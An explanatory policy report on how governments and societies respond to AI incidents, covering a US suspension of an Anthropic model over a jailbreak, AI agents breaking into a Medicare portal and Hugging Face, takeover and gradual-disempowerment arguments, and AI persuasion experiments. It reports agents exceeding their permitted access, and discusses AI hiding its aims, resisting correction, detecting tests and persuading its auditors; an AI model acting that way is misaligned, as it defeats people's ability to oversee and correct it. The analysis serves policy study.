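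Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company tested eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted its product back. But if the results are right, the order took almost nothing away from attackers and stopped people from using Mythos 5 to protect software.

Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, computing power for testing them, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks. Fortune (2026)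 reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

The suspension ended through negotiation. There was no published test that Fable 5 had failed in June and passed by July, so another company would struggle to know what might get its own model suspended.

### Was the order legal?

Commerce relied on export control law, which normally covers items such as chips and weapons parts. It used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. According to Rozenshtein, this case was the first time anyone had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

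It is far from clear that letting a model answer a foreigner's question counts as exporting the model. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, but only if somebody "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user of Fable 5 types a request and gets a reply without seeing the weights or the code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and said in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release.

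The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers, as in distillation. The essay counters that people can also reconstruct a finished program's source code, with difficulty, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as this kind of export. Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that some answers could themselves be controlled technology if they help someone build tools for cyberattacks. But the letter restricted the models as a whole, including their answers on unrelated subjects such as cooking.

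Commerce also cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, then applied it to foreigners from every country. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover such access. The legal argument against the order seems stronger than the argument for it, though Rozenshtein considers the authority at least plausible. A company sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the order a week later.

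The order also shut off Fable 5 for everyone partly by accident. If Anthropic had been able to check users' citizenship, the model would have stayed available to every American citizen, including criminals. The law exempts software that is already widely available, so it would be hard to use against an open-weight model after release. It also would not have stopped the attacks by OpenAI's agents in June and July, since the attacks didn't depend on foreigners having access to the agents.

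### Europe's slower, clearer powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Companies that refuse can face fines of up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

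These powers fit an AI emergency much better than export controls do, because a developer can see in advance what the Commission may ask for and why. But they may be slower, because the Commission would normally gather evidence and hear from the company before acting. The Commission has had these powers for only a few months, so it is too early to say whether it could act over a weekend.

The EU has delayed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan. They were due to start in August 2026 but will now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The delay gives companies more time to comply. It also postpones a duty to report serious incidents involving these systems, so Europe will have less information about failures in ordinary workplaces than it had planned.

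### Who can judge the evidence?

A government that can turn a model off still needs to know when it should. The UK's AISI and the American CAISI, now renamed CAISSI, are the obvious bodies to advise it. Both can test how well a model carries out simulated cyberattacks, as they did with Kimi K3, and try to break its safeguards. According to Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private organisations helped to test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before its release. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

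CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which sent the letter. CAISI later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department had shut down a model whose original safeguards impressed its own experts. Either the department had information that those experts lacked, or it did not give their judgement enough weight when it acted that Friday afternoon.

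Part of the problem is that there is no agreed way to measure how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily an attacker could use them, and how easily others could find them. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on added capability because weaker models could do the same things. A government should not let a company grade jailbreaks of its own models, but it could use a scale like this to explain why one model has to go offline while another stays up.

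Lee and Hedlin put AISI's annual budget at nearly $90 million, compared with $15 million for its American counterpart. Yet American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one. AISI had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. OpenAI's search for past incidents alone would use up the American agency's annual budget in about a month.

More money would not solve the agencies' lack of access. Neither agency can force a company to hand over a model, and both mostly work on models that companies have released or are about to release. The agent that entered the Medicare portal, however, was running in an internal test. To catch a similar incident, an outside evaluator would need to see how a company uses its models day to day, or at least get its incident records.

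### A channel between Washington and Beijing

If an AI agent accidentally entered a foreign power company's network, officials there might well take it for a deliberate attack, which could cause a much bigger problem than the Medicare breach. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how Washington or Beijing would reassure the other in such a case.

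In September 2026, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks. The White House said the talks would begin by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the September summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

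In November, the United States and China were still setting up a direct line for AI incidents. Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, saying that the line would let each country quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its models. The two countries had not publicly settled what would count as an incident or who would answer.

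Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Afterwards, Bessent highlighted an agreement that humans should always be involved in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement is welcome, but it does not help an official decide whether a break-in by an American company's agent was an accident. Trump also told leaders at the wider meeting that the United States opposes any global regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, so cooperation between the two countries is unlikely to become binding soon.

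Lee and Hedlin's more basic objection is that neither government gets the information it would need to pass on. If the Medicare portal had been Chinese, the line would have been useless for at least the 54 days when OpenAI didn't know about the breach, and quite possibly for the next 30. China has wide powers over its AI companies, and its internet regulator recently began requiring safety tests and protection against loss of control. But China spreads its oversight across several ministries and has no central body of experts like AISI, so a Chinese official who answered a call might have to contact several other offices before giving an answer.

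A channel could still be useful before anyone fixes these problems, because officials who already know each other can at least say "we are looking into it" within an hour.

### Rehearsals

Governments rehearse for floods and terrorist attacks, but they have done little to rehearse for AI emergencies. The American cybersecurity agency CISA ran an exercise in June 2024 in which more than 50 experts from government and industry responded to a simulated security incident in an AI system. It held another that September, and in January 2025 published a guide for companies on voluntarily sharing information about such incidents. This was useful groundwork, but the exercises took place well before AI agents began attacking other organisations on their own.

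Think tanks have run most of the more recent exercises. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026, whose players included former federal officials. In the scenario, China stirs up Americans' anger about job losses and AI safety, and the campaign then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to work out who was responsible in time to respond, because protest, foreign propaganda and hacking were hard to tell apart. They also found that state and local officials might face the trouble first, without clear communication from federal agencies or a good understanding of the systems involved.

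In July 2026, members of Congress took part in an exercise at another think tank, CSIS, in which they had to respond to AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a simulated crisis over Taiwan (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are also reportedly running scenarios in which an AI system gets out of control (Tom's Hardware, *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*).

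A two-hour game with invented events can show what officials think they would lack, but it is weak evidence of how their agencies would perform. The players also know they are in a crisis, whereas Services Australia had to recognise one from an email. An agency could learn a lot cheaply by sending a realistic warning to its own public inbox late one night and timing how long it took to reach a minister.

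### Is existing emergency law enough?

The best argument against new emergency powers for AI is that governments already have broad ones. The Commerce Department found a way to take Fable 5 offline within hours. Other laws deal with the consequences of a disaster whatever its cause, so governments could use them without proving that AI was responsible. If an AI agent cut the power to a city, British ministers could make temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, and an American president could send federal money and staff under the Stafford Act.

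General powers also don't depend on lawmakers guessing the danger correctly. California's definition of a reportable loss of control requires a death or injury, which already looks too narrow after the summer of 2026. A legislature that wrote a detailed AI emergency law today could easily make a similar mistake.

But disaster law mostly helps after the damage is done. It does little to make a company disclose a near miss, and a government can't use it without knowing that something has happened. Criminal law can also be hard to apply, because hacking offences usually require intent. Australia is investigating whether the Medicare breach was a crime, but OpenAI says it did not intend what its agent did.

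It is not obvious that other American powers would have worked better than export controls for restricting Fable 5. The Harvard Law Review essay considers the emergency economic powers behind American sanctions, which the Treasury already uses to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But Congress has barred their use against "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers. An existing national emergency over communications technology is also a poor fit, because it was meant to keep foreign threats out of American systems, not to stop Americans from offering a service abroad.

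Improvised powers can also make people less willing to share bad news. Amazon's researchers found a flaw, and within days a product used around the world became unavailable. The next company to find a jailbreak in a partner's model might hesitate to write it down. Some people suspected that the order was a punishment, because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military work and reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Even if they were wrong, the government had published no standard it could use to show that.

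Rozenshtein therefore wants Congress to decide when and how the government may block a model. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for something similar, with third-party assessments and protection against political favouritism. Using such a law would take longer than sending a letter, unless it also allowed a short emergency suspension that expired automatically if the government could not produce its evidence by a deadline. If the deadline were five days, Commerce could still have acted on 12 June, but it would have had to produce its evidence by 17 June, almost two weeks before Fable 5 came back.

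## Which dangers can society not adapt to?

The American government could turn Fable 5 off because Anthropic obeyed its order and the model did nothing to stop either of them. When the order proved too broad, officials could reverse it. Most of the defences described so far depend on people being able to correct mistakes like this, by finding out why something went wrong and making a change before it happens again.

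This kind of learning requires that people notice the harm, that society survive the first instance of it, and that the people who must respond still have the power to do so.

### Three conditions for learning from harm

The hole in the ozone layer shows how easily people can miss a harm. For decades, fridges and spray cans released gases called CFCs, which break down the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone above their Antarctic station. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low readings, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. Once countries knew about the loss, they adapted quickly, agreeing to limit CFCs two years later. Harm from AI may be harder to spot. Bernardi and colleagues expect AI's role in causing harm to be far more indirect and diffuse than the role of cigarettes in lung disease.

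Aviation has learned a lot from disasters because each crash leaves other people alive to investigate. After two Comet jets broke up in the air in 1954, engineers put a Comet's body in a water tank and varied the pressure until the metal cracked. Manufacturers designed later jets to resist this kind of fatigue. Physicists on the Manhattan Project faced the possibility that the first nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere on fire, which would have left no one to investigate. They had to do the calculations before the test, and concluded that the atmosphere would not ignite.

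People can also notice a harm, survive it and still be unable to stop it. In 1959 the Chinese defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward, a campaign of forced collective farming and rapid industrialisation that was causing a famine. Mao Zedong dismissed him, and the famine went on for about two more years, killing tens of millions of people in all.

### Does adaptation work against loss of control?

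The July attack on Hugging Face was at least a brief loss of control, and it met all three conditions. Hugging Face noticed the break-in, the damage was limited, and OpenAI could still stop its agents and strengthen its safeguards. Society can therefore learn from some losses of control.

A much more capable AI system might give society no chance to adapt. If it had a goal that people would stop it from pursuing, it would have a reason to behave well until they could no longer stop it. The first serious failure people saw might then be one they could not reverse. Nobody has observed an AI system do this successfully. The argument is about what a capable system with a lasting goal would have reason to do, and it depends on assumptions that researchers dispute.

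Toner explicitly excludes AI takeover from her argument for adaptation buffers. People have long dealt with technologies that put more powerful tools into the wrong hands, and she sees buffers as a variation on how they usually cope. She is "much less sanguine" that adaptation would help with machines more capable than people, because people have never dealt with such machines. A buffer also helps little when the danger comes from an unreleased model, as it did for Hugging Face.

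Bernardi and colleagues, by contrast, list adaptations even for a world that relies more and more on AI decision-makers. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because their scenario is a gradual, voluntary handover in which, for the most part, nobody is struggling with an AI for control. They also offer the measures as illustrations and make no claims about their merits. Adaptation could well help a society that is delegating too much and still fail against a system that resists giving the decisions back. But their scenario ends with a possible catastrophe caused by AI decision-makers whose goals conflict with people's, and it is unclear which of their measures would still work by then.

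| Measure | If the AI system accepts correction | If a capable AI system resists correction |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AI out of high-stakes roles until trials show it is trustworthy, as with new medicines | Keeps out systems that decide badly | Helps, unless the system behaves well only during trials |
| Require a person to approve certain decisions | Catches some mistakes | Helps if the action is impossible without that person, who may still be misled |
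| Audit AI decisions before acting on them | Finds errors and bias | Does little if people can't follow the decisions and need other AI systems to audit them |
| Protect whistleblowers | Exposes companies that hide problems | Helps only if a person knows about the problem |
| Share reports of incidents | Reveals patterns that one institution would miss | Helps with early failures |
| Remove harmful AI decision-makers, much as competition authorities act against harmful corporate decisions | Works if the authority acts in time | Fails, because people can't remove the system |

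Measures hold up best when people put them in place before an AI system has much power. For example, a 2023 US Senate bill aimed to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons without human control. If a launch physically required two officers to turn keys, an AI system that could only send messages would have to persuade or deceive both of them. Removing an AI system from the chain of command after it had gained power would be much harder. This kind of adaptation is close to prevention, because it has to be in place before anyone has seen the harm.

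### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if every AI system did what its owner asked and none resisted correction.

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people partly because people deliberately control them, such as by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy, but more because institutions need people. Cafés sell the coffee that people like because customers have money to spend, and most customers have money because employers need their work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given them reasons to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders.

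AI could remove much of the need for human labor. If it becomes better and cheaper than people at most work, a company that keeps people in charge of its investments and suppliers will become less competitive than one that doesn't. Each company then has a reason to hand decisions to AI, even if its managers would prefer that no company did. Young people have less reason to learn skills that AI may soon have, and employers have less reason to teach them, which makes AI more likely to replace workers. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise at first and collapse shortly before AI can do every task. If the model is right, workers may be unusually well paid when they most need to prepare for the collapse.

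Governments would get less of their money from workers and more from AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil, which can give less attention to their citizens. AI could also make protest less effective, because automated police and surveillance systems would not refuse orders as officers sometimes do.

AI could also remove a cultural safeguard against destructive ideologies. Communities that adopt a very destructive ideology tend to fail, and the ideology then loses the people who spread it. If AI systems wrote, recommended and passed on most of what people read, such an ideology could keep spreading after those communities had failed.

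Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce each other. Companies that profit from AI could spend the money on lobbying and advertising for more AI. Attempts to help might also backfire. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people who had lost their jobs could live on it, but they would become dependent on a state that needed them less and less.

In the milder outcome, people are comfortable but have little say in what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar route from job losses to poverty. It concludes that society would have to do much of the work of managing the risk, by controlling how it integrates AI and making sure people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues' argument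 implies that this kind of adaptation works only while governments still have a reason to provide it.

Society would find it hard to learn from gradual disempowerment, even though it involves no sudden disaster. Economic growth and better public services could hide the harm, and people would have less power to respond as it grew.

The comparison with oil states only partly supports the argument. Norway found large oil reserves in 1969 and is still one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it had strong institutions before it had oil money. But Norway still needs its citizens' work and taxes, and no country has yet shown what happens to a democracy that needs neither.

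### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) doubts that people would accept this decline so passively. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include plenty of feedback that makes the problem worse but none that holds it back. He expects people to organise, resist and change course rather than drift towards catastrophe.

Jedlička also argues that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause the failure by making customers withdraw their money. Similarly, the belief that very powerful AI is coming could cause a political upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the AI arrives. He doesn't claim that the upheaval would turn out well, and it could lead to either good laws or violent conflict. His argument therefore makes a smooth decline less likely, but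 it doesn't show that people would be safe.

Kulveit and colleagues can reply that resistance works because institutions need the people who resist. A strike hurts an employer who can't replace the strikers. A government that limits AI may also fall behind competitors that don't. But this reply is much stronger at a late stage, when AI has replaced most workers, than in 2026, when employers and governments still depend on people. A public backlash could preserve that dependence if it comes early enough.

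History partly supports Jedlička. The British government still collects taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say over them, so someone can keep a formal position after losing the power that came with it. But British kings lost much of their power through civil war, the execution of Charles I and revolution, so they noticed they were losing it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to Kulveit and colleagues, objects that handing decisions to AI systems could be good if the systems are aligned, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. Such systems might even give people more effective control over their situation. The essay guesses that gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, and questions why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerge.

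Much depends on whom the AI systems are aligned with. A tax office's AI system could serve the tax office without serving taxpayers, and a company's system could maximise profits in ways that few of its customers would choose. If the systems answer to a few owners or officials, power becomes concentrated in the hands of those people. This danger differs from the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, but most people would lose their influence in either case.

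If wages disappeared, some people could live on dividends from shares in AI companies, but many people own few shares or none. Shareholders would also depend on the state to enforce their property rights, and anyone who lost their savings would be much worse off than if they could still earn a wage.

80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, reports in its profile *Gradual disempowerment* that people disagree about how serious the problem is and that it is unclear what anyone could do about it. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment. They propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue, but expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a limit the more money it costs them. They also want to strengthen people's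 influence directly, for example with faster democratic processes and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests.

The argument gives good reason to think that people's influence rests partly on being needed, but much weaker reason to think that people would fail to act while they still had influence.

### Can AI talk people out of responding?

To act in time, people have to judge correctly what AI is doing to them, but by then AI may be supplying many of the arguments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and skilled humans change people's minds, using four experiments that covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

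In the first three experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Participants were randomly assigned a human or an AI persuader without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best in most groups could win up to £1,000. The debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, also chose the policies and got paid time to research them. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with the control group.

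| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | The list of issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
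| Elite debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a tool based on the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let debaters see what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but the improvement in their results was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was clearly more persuasive than the AI systems.

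The AI systems' main advantage was probably how much information they could deliver. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the systems did no better than the coached debaters.

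In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the average gift rose by 21 pence when participants talked to an AI model and by 7 pence when they talked to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants again, most of them about ten months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI systems nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. One conversation is therefore unlikely to change public opinion, but people talk to chatbots often, and nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

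The experiments also left out much of what protects people in ordinary life. The participants were paid to talk with a stranger and heard only one side. In an election, both sides could use AI. Much might then depend on the companies that build the models, because they could decide which positions their models will argue for.

Some participants may have changed their minds because they heard good arguments for the first time. It is more worrying that participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation ($r = 0.05$) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. If an AI company or an AI system used false evidence to convince people that a danger was under control, many might not notice.

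The people who oversee AI systems could face the same problem. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could try to influence the people who audit it. An official who has to approve an AI system's decision may be a weak safeguard if the system also writes the case for approving it. Their experiment with slower AI suggests a simple precaution, which is to limit the system to a short written case and give the official plenty of time to check it. A second official who has not talked to the system could also review the decision. No one has yet shown that these precautions work against a capable system that is trying to mislead them.

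### Where prevention has to come first

Prevention is the main defence against disasters so large that society might not recover from the first one, such as a highly capable AI system that hides its aims and resists correction, or the worst imaginable engineered pandemic. People can, however, adapt to gradual disempowerment in its early stages. For instance, they could track how many major business decisions AI systems make, and pass laws while governments still need their votes and taxes. Once they have lost that influence, they will no longer be able to adapt.

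The extent to which society could adapt to loss of control over AI depends largely on two disputed assumptions. The first is that AI systems will develop lasting goals that conflict with people's and will hide those goals well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote down many of their plans and rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, which suggests that developers may get more warnings. But developers can't count on this, because models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. The second assumption is that an AI system or group of systems could do irreversible damage before people and their other AI systems stopped it. If either assumption is wrong, loss of control may look more like a series of serious accidents that society could learn from.

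Even a small chance that both are right matters if developers take it repeatedly. If each new generation of models has a probability $p$ of causing an unrecoverable failure, the chance of getting through $n$ generations safely is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If each generation of AI carried a 2% risk of disaster, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of getting through 20 generations would be about 67%. Airlines became safer because investigators learned from crashes. The risk from AI might not fall in the same way, because developers may learn very little about the next generation from one that passes without trouble.

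Preventing loss of control is more practical than preventing misuse. Criminals can use old models that anyone can download, but the most capable systems come from a few companies with enormous computing clusters. Toner finds chip export controls much more realistic for limiting how many developers can build such clusters than for preventing misuse. She also sees promise in chip features that could help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an agreement on advanced AI, though these need much more technical work. Both ideas work only while dangerous systems are very expensive to train. As costs fall, governments will have to prevent loss of control in many more places.

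## Which gaps are most pressing?

A government preparing for AI shocks could train more intensive-care nurses, replace old hospital equipment, pay for alignment research or hire people to inspect AI companies, but it can't do all of these at full speed in the same year. To choose well, officials need to know how prepared the country already is, and researchers have only recently begun to work out how to measure that.

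### Measuring a country

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) uses a method from research on natural disasters. Nobody can directly observe how well a country would handle an AI-aided attack, so the framework uses three groups of indicators, figures that stand in for preparedness.

Vulnerability means the conditions that make a society easier to harm, such as heavy reliance on online banking or a shortage of hospital beds. Coping capacity means the resources that help a society respond and recover right after a shock, such as emergency cyber teams and stocks of medicine. Adaptive capacity means longer-term policies that make later shocks less likely or less harmful, such as DNA screening and training more security staff.

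Gandhi and colleagues tried this out on Australia, using public data on two kinds of danger. The table shows some of what they found.

| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 30.5% of businesses with ten or more staff had suffered an attack, compared with an OECD average of 19.5% | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 4.6 |
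| Coping capacity | A national response centre works around the clock | Two of six Queensland hospitals in a survey had trained for such an attack in the past year |
| Adaptive capacity | 15% of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024 | Suppliers don't have to screen DNA orders |

Gandhi and colleagues concluded that Australia could probably improve its medical stockpiles, its screening of dangerous materials and its government's computer security. They couldn't say whether Australia was prepared enough, because they had not defined adequate preparation and had no comparable figures for other countries.

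Many of their sources were themselves rankings, which show how countries compare with each other but not how well prepared they are. For example, on one measure of how well countries oversee risky biological research, Australia came second in the world with a score of only 50%.

Some of the evidence also conflicts. One international index puts Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, as a role model for others, even though only 15% of government bodies met the required practices. When OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal in June 2026, Services Australia didn't notice, which fits the low compliance rate better than the top-tier rating. One break-in can't settle which indicator is more accurate, but it shows why both should be checked against events.

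Other indicators are rough substitutes. Gandhi and colleagues use the number of software developers on GitHub to stand in for the number of cybersecurity professionals. They had Claude grade part of Australia's chemical and biological defence planning against a NATO standard, and it gave a B-minus. They also rely heavily on the Global Health Security Index, but high scores on that index didn't help countries in the early months of COVID-19. They call the whole exercise preliminary, which seems right.

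One way to get a baseline would be to measure slack, the time a defender has minus the time it needs, instead of ranking defenders. A defender that needs more time than it has isn't ready, whatever its rank. Services Australia took the portal offline five days after OpenAI's email arrived, and that response time is more useful for planning than a ranking. A government could collect many such response times through surprise exercises.

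This would work only for dangers people can foresee. Gandhi and colleagues considered including loss of control but left it out, because nobody had yet defined it well enough to assess a society's capacity to deal with it. Officials therefore have no comparable measure for the danger society may be least able to adapt to.

### Measuring a company

Gandhi and colleagues suggested that companies could use a country's score to decide how cautiously to release a model there. A year later, *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how a company's decisions about AI agents affect everyone else's resilience, whether or not the company trains its own models.

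Of the 16 indicators, four measure vulnerability, including how widely a company deploys its agents and how much the agents may do without asking anyone. Four measure coping capacity, including whether someone can stop an agent quickly and whether the company repairs the damage when an agent makes a mistake. The other eight measure adaptive capacity, including whether the company reports incidents publicly and lets outsiders attack the system to find its weaknesses.

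The researchers chose Microsoft for a trial because its agents reach many companies and governments and because it publishes an unusual amount about how it manages the agents. They searched 21 public documents for 306 keywords, kept 142 relevant passages and judged what each committed Microsoft to.

Microsoft did best where safety helps to sell products. It described in detail how it gives each agent an identity with limited permissions, how it tests what agents can do, and what security tools it offers. It did worse where a promise might cost money, such as setting limits in advance, committing to shut agents down in an emergency, compensating people harmed by agents, and disclosing incidents. Many high-risk uses trigger an internal notification rather than a ban.

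Limits on risk came up in 25 passages, more than any other subject, and repairing errors came up in 15, yet these are two of the areas where Simons and colleagues found the commitments weak. Counting passages would have hidden this pattern, because a company can write a lot about a danger without promising to do anything specific.

The study covers only what Microsoft says in public, so Simons and colleagues can't tell whether the company does more in private or less than it claims. This could matter a lot. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI could truthfully have described its system for monitoring agents' reasoning, and readers wouldn't have known that the monitors were off during the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. A high score is mostly evidence of good documents until someone checks, as Simons and colleagues suggest, whether companies with better scores have fewer or milder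 incidents.

### Do resilience measures work?

Even a complete list of a country's defences wouldn't show how much protection they give. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) found that evidence from AI-related harms is sparse. The evidence is weaker for some measures than for others. Plans for responding to a cyberattack are fairly mature, for example, while software that detects AI-generated content is at an early stage. What works also depends on a country's language, wealth and institutions, so a measure that succeeds in one country may not work in another.

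The lack of evidence justifies running more trials, but not waiting for their results before acting. Hospitals knew that masks and backup generators were useful long before anyone asked about AI, and a danger with a four-month buffer will arrive before most trials finish. A sensible government would immediately fund measures that have worked against similar threats, and test new or expensive ones as it introduces them.

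### Money promised and money spent

Known spending on resilience to AI is small, apart from the OpenAI Foundation's pledge of $25 billion. Bengio and colleagues list AISI seed grants for projects that protect societal systems, worth up to £200,000 each and up to £4 million in total. Anthropic announced $10 million for research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects.

The $25 billion covers both AI resilience and life sciences, and nobody outside the foundation knows how it will divide the money. The foundation set no deadline when it announced the pledge in October 2025, as WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) points out. In a footnote, Zaremba says only that the foundation will invest the money "in the years ahead".

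The foundation granted only $7.6 million in 2024, of which about $2 million went to an AI safety fund and to alignment research at Berkeley, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In 2025 it granted about $41 million, almost all of it to community organisations. In October 2026 it granted another $50 million to help 163 community groups explore how AI could support services such as housing advice and local journalism (OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026)). The community grants may support good causes, but they would do little to help a hospital under attack.

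The OpenAI Foundation's spending rose sharply in 2026. By mid-year, it was finalising over $130 million in grants for AI resilience. By December, it had approved $1 billion in grants of all kinds over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report that doesn't make clear who supplied the figures.

OpenAI, rather than its foundation, promised another $1 billion for cyberdefence in September. The News International's *OpenAI pledges $1 billion for cyberdefense as AI safety scrutiny mounts* (2026) describes this as subsidised access to OpenAI's security tools. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) adds that it includes training and technical help, starting with companies that run essential services in the United States. The help could be valuable,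 but its dollar value depends on the prices OpenAI sets for its own products, and some of the companies may later become paying customers.

| Funder | Amount | Stage | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Up to £4 million | Awarded as seed grants | Protecting societal systems |
| Anthropic | $10 million | Announced | Research and policy on AI's economic effects |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Pledged, with no deadline | AI resilience and life sciences together |
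| OpenAI Foundation | $1 billion | Approved by December 2026, several hundred million paid | All its grants |
| OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million | Being finalised in mid-2026 | AI resilience |
| OpenAI | $1 billion | Pledged in September 2026 | Subsidised use of its security tools, with training and technical help |

The amounts in the table overlap, since the foundation's smaller grants count towards its larger pledge. They are also tiny next to what companies spend on AI. OpenAI was on track to spend $45 billion more than it took in during 2026, or about $123 million a day, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which cites unnamed sources. The $130 million in resilience grants would cover roughly a day of that shortfall, and all of AISI's seed grants would cover about an hour.

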